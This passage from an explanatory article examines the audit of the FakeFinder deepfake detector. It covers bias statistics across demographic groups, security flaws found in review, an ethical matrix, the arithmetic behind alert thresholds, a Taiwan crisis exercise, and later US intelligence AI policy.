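share flagged = π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

For South Asian faces, the detector had a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so the share of videos it flagged equaled the share that were fake. The accuracy ratios imply that about 80% of the White group's videos were fake, and the detector flagged about 78.5% of that group's videos. The flagged share for the South Asian group was 0.694 times as large, or about 55%. A detector that made no mistakes on the South Asian group would therefore still fail the test if 55% of the group's videos were fake.

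The same method can check whether the slides' separate tables describe the same model and videos. They almost certainly do, because for Black faces the accuracy ratio calculated from the adverse impact and error ratios is about 0.969, which matches the published figure.

Brennen and Ashley suspected that the low ratio came from having too few South Asian examples, and that shortage is a plausible reason for the uneven mix. Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues estimated that the preview dataset was about 3% South Asian and 9% East Asian, which would be about two and six people if those are shares of the 66 people. BNH.AI concluded that real and fake videos were fairly evenly spread across the groups, but this is hard to reconcile with 55% and 80%, at least for the subset behind these ratios.

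The adverse impact ratio suits hiring better than deepfake detection. Every applicant wants the job, so a group with a lower selection rate is at a disadvantage. Being flagged is bad for someone in a real video but is the correct result for a fake. The error rates are more informative here because they are calculated separately for real and fake videos.

### Average scores and the test clips

The t-tests on the training clips were more reassuring. NTechLab's average score for fakes was 0.948 for White faces, 0.926 for Black faces, 0.964 for East Asian faces and 0.972 for South Asian faces. The two Asian groups scored significantly higher than White faces, but the difference between Black and White faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). Yet the detector missed more than three times as large a share of fakes with Black faces as with White faces. Each very low score is a missed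 fake, but a few of them barely change an average of 0.9 or more.

The test also assumes that the videos are independent. The preview dataset has an average of 79 clips per person, so many clips show the same faces. The p-values therefore make the results look more certain than they are.

The gaps were much larger on the test clips. NTechLab's average scores for fakes differed by 10.67% between White and Black faces and by 11.08% between men and women. Brennen and Ashley called these results problematic but didn't say which group scored lower in either comparison.

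Selimsef, whose results were reported in less detail, also failed the four-fifths rule only for South Asian faces. It was more likely to be wrong about the other racial groups than about White people, and about men than about women. Hazirbas and colleagues had also found that Selimsef did worse on men. NTechLab did worse on women in the training clips, missing about 2.3% of fakes for women and 1.0% for men, so one FakeFinder detector's results can't be assumed to hold for the others.

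Selimsef's accuracy fell sharply from the training clips to the test clips for every group. The auditors took this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Accuracy may also have fallen because Facebook had lowered the frame rate, resolution or encoding quality of two-thirds of the test clips but none of the training clips.

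Brennen and Ashley defended the results as "an important starting point" and advised IQT Labs to test the other four detectors as well. They also recommended repeating the tests regularly while the tool is in use and exploring ways to reduce the bias, such as changing the loss function, the formula for error that a model learns to minimise. Further tests could also cover combined groups, such as Black women, which BNH.AI did not consider.

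### Later evidence on other detectors

Two studies from 2026 looked for similar gaps in other detectors, with many more examples. In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) made nearly 380,000 fake clips from recordings of 496 volunteers. Most of the gaps they found between men and women, or between White and non-White people, were below 0.04 in AUC. The largest was 0.064, for the SpeechForensics detector, which had an AUC of 0.811 on White people and 0.747 on non-White people. One detector's gaps also depended on its training data, staying below 0.016 after training on one dataset but growing after training on another. These results are encouraging, but AUC measures only how well a detector ranks videos. Two groups can have the same AUC and very different false positive rates at the threshold an analyst uses.

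Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) measured false positives directly in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* and found much larger gaps. They compared ten existing detectors on 329,309 images from a collection of real and AI-generated faces introduced in *AI-Face* by Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024). False positive rates were highest for dark-skinned people. A detector based on EfficientNet-B4, from the family of image networks that several of FakeFinder's detectors use, wrongly flagged 33.0% of real images in its worst group and about 9% in its best. Yet it had the smallest difference between skin-tone groups in the overall share of images flagged, so a test like the adverse impact ratio would have made it look like the fairest of the ten.

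Ezeakunne and colleagues then trained a detector to perform about equally well across groups. It kept the false positive rate below 3.4% in all six combinations of gender and skin tone. Its error rates varied more on images from Facebook's DFDC, where the best and worst groups differed by up to 14.7 percentage points, compared with at least 47 points for the ten older detectors.

Their experiments also suggest that changing the loss function, as the auditors proposed, needs care. In a smaller training run, they balanced the groups in the training data and added penalties for unequal treatment, but left out the part of their method that keeps training stable. The detector learned to call every image fake, so every group had a false positive rate of 100%.

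## Whether it was ready for government analysts

IQT Labs' auditors concluded that FakeFinder was not ready for real decisions. Besides the face-swap limit and the uneven errors, their main finding was that it is a prototype, not a production tool. Brennen and Ashley called prototypes an essential way to test new capabilities, but they worried that users would overestimate how mature this one was. That was a recurring problem in the 169 AI failures they collected with BNH.AI, as were models that relied on irrelevant features of their data and tools whose owners had apparently not thought about privacy before deploying them.

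### The security review

FakeFinder had at least eight cloud servers, shared storage and a registry of containers to protect, and a flaw could lie in any of its parts or in the connections between them.

The auditors first listed every software library that each program depends on, with its version, and looked each one up in public databases of known vulnerabilities. A program may never use the faulty part of a library, so they checked each match against FakeFinder's own code.

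The cloud services could be misconfigured in too many ways to list, so Brennen and Ashley examined only the set-up described in FakeFinder's documentation. In that set-up, operators give the detectors' servers an account with read-only access to storage. An operator who isn't authorized to create that account might give the servers a more powerful one, which an intruder could use to tamper with the stored models.

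The testers did not try fuzzing, which means feeding a program many normal and malformed inputs to see what makes it fail. Few ready-made tools could generate enough varied video, and the testers had no time to build one. This gap matters because analysts would use FakeFinder on files from unknown and possibly hostile sources.

Ashley found the most serious flaw simply by reading the code. The main problems and the auditors' recommendations were:

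| Problem | Consequence | Recommended fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked file uploads | An outsider without a login could run code and take over the system | Tell affected users and rewrite the functions involved |
| Debugging left on | The auditors gained access to the detectors and their weights | Turn debugging off in released code and make storage read-only where possible |
| Unencrypted internal traffic | An intruder on the network could intercept messages between servers | Encrypt the traffic, using certificates |
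| Complicated set-up | Operators could easily misconfigure it | Automate the set-up |

An attacker could use the upload flaw to view other users' files, change FakeFinder's code while it was running, steal cloud credentials, start new servers and corrupt the stored containers. At an intelligence agency, access to users' files would reveal which videos analysts were checking. Theft of the detectors would matter less, because their developers had already made them public. Tampering would be worse, since the web page could go on showing plausible scores. Brennen and Ashley also warned that ordinary monitoring of traffic in and out of the system might miss such an attack, because much of the activity stays inside a single cloud account.

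An agency could reduce the risk from outsiders by running FakeFinder on an isolated network. It would still face risks from its own staff and from malicious video files.

An attacker could exploit any of these flaws without being skilled at fooling a neural network. Drawing on this audit and two later ones, Brennen argued that attackers usually take the easiest way in, which is often the software around a model. When her team tested the language model RoBERTa, they found a previously unknown weakness in Jupyter, a program that people commonly use to run such models.

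Brennen and Ashley wrote that they were working with FakeFinder's developers to fix the upload flaw, but they did not report a completed fix. Brennen's 2023 lessons don't mention one either. Anyone who wants to run the tool would be safer assuming the flaw is still there until they have checked the current code.

### The ethical matrix

The auditors judged the ethics of FakeFinder for one use, by an imagined analyst with a pile of found videos. Brennen later turned this into a general rule that an audit should cover how a model is used as well as the model itself. The use matters because the acceptable number of false negatives depends on how much harm each one would cause.

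Brennen and Ashley then filled in an ethical matrix, a thought exercise that Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn had described in a book chapter. It is a table with one row for each group that a tool could affect and three columns, for autonomy, well-being and justice. Each cell holds the ways the tool could affect that group in that respect. The first version had six rows:

- FakeFinder's developers
- the people who built the detectors
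- future users, imagined as intelligence analysts
- people filmed for the training data
- people in videos that users upload
- Facebook, which owned the training data

The auditors interviewed the developers about their goals and the risks they had considered, and marked the most serious concerns in red and less urgent ones in yellow. They then showed the matrix to people with no connection to FakeFinder: legal counsel, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist. After these conversations, they made a second version that focused on false positives and false negatives and added media consumers and video producers.

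The additions are useful because they include people who never use the tool. A false negative could leave a viewer believing a fake. Even a correct result could harm a satirist if an analyst assumes that anyone who makes a deepfake means to deceive. Brennen later gave another reason for consulting outsiders: data scientists tend to favour AI models, and a team of like-minded people may value agreement over describing a problem accurately.

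The two main risks were that users could not see what criteria the detectors used and that the detectors might treat people in the videos differently by race or gender. The auditors recommended making the criteria clearer on the web page and correcting the bias before anyone used the tool in production. On the first risk, Brennen later wrote that the face-swap limit would not have been a concern if IQT Labs had advertised FakeFinder as a face-swap detector. That seems too generous, because similar detectors have done badly on newer face swaps.

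The matrix helps a team find concerns but not weigh them against each other. Brennen and Ashley's list of groups also omits the officials who would read an analyst's report and act on it, though a mistake could do the most damage when it reaches them.

### What a score may be used for

The auditors advised any organisation that adopts FakeFinder to first write a policy on how its staff may use the results. At a minimum, the policy should recognise that nobody can fully describe which manipulations the tool will flag, that people make deepfakes for many reasons, some of them harmless, and that a score is only a probability. The auditors also advised setting thresholds in advance but gave no number. The right threshold depends on what action the organisation would take in response to a score.

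Take the earlier hypothetical batch of 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and a somewhat better detector, which still catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags only 3% of the real videos. It flags 90 fakes and 297 real videos, so about 23% of its alerts are correct. In general, if π is the share of videos that are fake, t the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of real videos that it wrongly flags, then

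share of alerts that are correct = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

For half the alerts to be correct in this example, f would have to fall to about 0.9%.

A detector can save analysts a lot of work even if most of its alerts are wrong. If checking a video takes five minutes, checking all 10,000 would take 833 hours, while checking only the 387 flagged ones would take 32 hours but miss ten fakes. Saving work is the auditors' main argument for such tools. There are other ways to spot deepfakes, but analysts can't review all the available video by hand.

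But the saving depends on error rates that FakeFinder's detectors may not achieve. When the winning detector in Facebook's contest was set to catch 90% of the fakes among the contest's internet videos, only 54% of the videos it flagged were fake. If about half of the internet videos were fake, as in the hidden test set as a whole, the detector must have flagged about 77% of the real ones. In the batch of 10,000, it would then flag about 7,600 real videos along with the 90 fakes. Only about 1% of its alerts would be correct, hardly better than choosing videos at random.

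Even with the better error rates, an alert would justify some actions and not others. Let p be the probability that a flagged video is fake, a the cost of acting on a video that turns out to be real, and b the cost of failing to act on one that turns out to be fake. Acting makes sense when

p > a / (a + b)

If a missed fake does 20 times as much harm as a needless manual check, a check is worthwhile whenever p is above about 5%. The 23% in the example is well above that. Telling a president that a video is fake requires p above 50% if a wrong warning would do as much harm as a missed one, so the analyst needs more evidence than the alert.

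An analyst can't read p off the web page, either. Suppose that 90% of the videos that score 0.9 are fake in a test set where half of all videos are fake. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds that a video is fake by nine. In the batch of 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the score raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A policy that allowed action on any score above 0.9 would therefore be much less strict than it sounds.

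The same threshold could also produce less reliable alerts for some groups than for others. The audit's ratios imply that NTechLab wrongly flagged about 0.5% of real videos with White faces and 3.2% of those with East Asian faces. If 1% of each group's videos were fake and NTechLab caught 90% of the fakes, about 65% of its alerts would be correct for White faces and 22% for East Asian faces. These false-alarm rates may be based on only two mistakes, so an organisation would need to measure them properly before setting a threshold.

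### An exercise about Taiwan

IQT and BNH.AI (later Luminos.Law) turned the audit into a role-playing exercise called "Deepfake Incident Response". The National Defense University ran it in September 2023 for students at its College of Information and Cyberspace, most of them senior military officers and officials. IQT had previously run it with groups from the intelligence agencies. In *Joint Force Quarterly* in July 2025, Brennan and colleagues described the exercise's FakeFinder as fictional, though they based its weaknesses on the audit.

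For a little over 90 minutes, the participants played an AI incident response team at a US intelligence agency. Their roles were data scientist, senior analyst, deputy director, foreign liaison officer, and the people responsible for law and privacy, communications, and information security. In the scenario, analysts had used FakeFinder to judge an important video, and the team received a report alleging that the tool performed badly. A moderator then introduced plot twists, including an imminent Chinese invasion of Taiwan, that left the team less and less time to check.

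The group argued over how to qualify its confidence and what might happen if it held the video back. It decided to go ahead with the intelligence, which turned out to be wrong, and in the story, the president's senior adviser rebuked the team.

Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, who had 20 years' experience in Air Force intelligence, played the senior analyst. She distrusted FakeFinder from the start and tried to keep the team's confidence in the video at medium or low. She also wanted more time for human analysts to check the result, and wanted others to blame any mistake on the tool rather than her team. These aims put her in conflict with the data scientist. She thought afterwards that the team had been slow partly because its members barely knew one another.

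Commander Hermie Mendoza, the deputy director, thought that arguing about accountability during the crisis would get in the way of supporting decision-makers. She wanted her team to speak frankly, find the cause and be open about the failure. She worried more that people come to trust a machine as they use it, which makes its mistakes harder to confront.

The two accounts show why it helps to settle responsibility beforehand. The U.S. Intelligence Community framework includes the questions of who should be accountable and whether those people know they are. An agency that had already answered them would have had less to argue about when time was short.

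Pagano-Wallace tried to make the deputy director less certain that the video was real, so the fictional tool's mistake was probably a false negative. The audit's best-known number is about false positives, but an analyst who misunderstands a low score can do just as much harm. Still, this was one session with one group, and the exercise's designer and both students helped write the article. The exercise illustrates how a team might misuse a detector, but not how often real teams would.

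It also isn't evidence that any agency has used FakeFinder. Brennen and Ashley wrote about imagined future users, and neither their posts nor the article reports a deployment.

### US guidance since the audit

The intelligence agencies' ethics framework is still in effect, with more legal force than it had during the audit. The statute in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* requires the director to keep the agencies' AI policies consistent with the framework's principles or any successor guidance. A December 2025 amendment also requires testing standards proportionate to risk, with benchmarks for performance, safety and fairness. Brennen had complained that the framework sets no pass mark for bias, and the new standards could fill that gap. But the statute's examples of common uses are machine translation, object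 detection and object recognition, with no mention of deepfakes.

*ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, covers much of what the auditors wanted. Agencies must follow the ethics framework or its successor, audit their AI systems periodically, and make sure staff can challenge or reject an AI system's findings. Staff remain accountable for any analysis that draws on AI. Agencies must usually also tell recipients of data when AI has substantially influenced it, which would let an official ask the right questions about a FakeFinder score.

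Most of the directive's rules do not apply to AI that is free to the public, if an agency uses it unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. On a plain reading, an agency could download FakeFinder and run it unchanged without the required audits, but repairing its flaws would bring it under the full directive. However, the December 2025 amendment requires the director to apply the agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to public models that run in classified environments.

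In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the 2024 memorandum on which ICD 505 bases its impact assessments and risk management. The new memorandum called for standard methods for testing AI in national security by early October, but some of these may not become public.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order in September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Intelligence Community now lists the ethics framework as the "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community". The list is weak evidence that a document is still in force, because it also includes the risk management framework that accompanied the 2024 memorandum. The statute and ICD 505 are better evidence.

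In November, Schlangen (2026) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Has a New Name* that the new term had not yet changed any law. But the order gave the White House science office until November 28 to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects systems able to do much more than automate discrete aspects of human intelligence. Schlangen warned that if such a definition replaced the current one, everyday government algorithms could fall outside federal oversight. A face-swap detector would be an obvious candidate because it automates one narrow task.

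The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is still developing its programme for evaluating deepfake detectors, which it describes in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*. On its page about the tests, NIST cites a 45–50% drop in detectors' performance between academic tests and operational use. Its test images show realistic faces of people who don't exist, and NIST alters some of them to mislead detectors while keeping them convincing to people. The administration's AI Action Plan recommends that NIST consider turning the programme into a formal guideline and a benchmark. The benchmark would be voluntary, so an agency could still adopt a detector that hadn't been tested on it.
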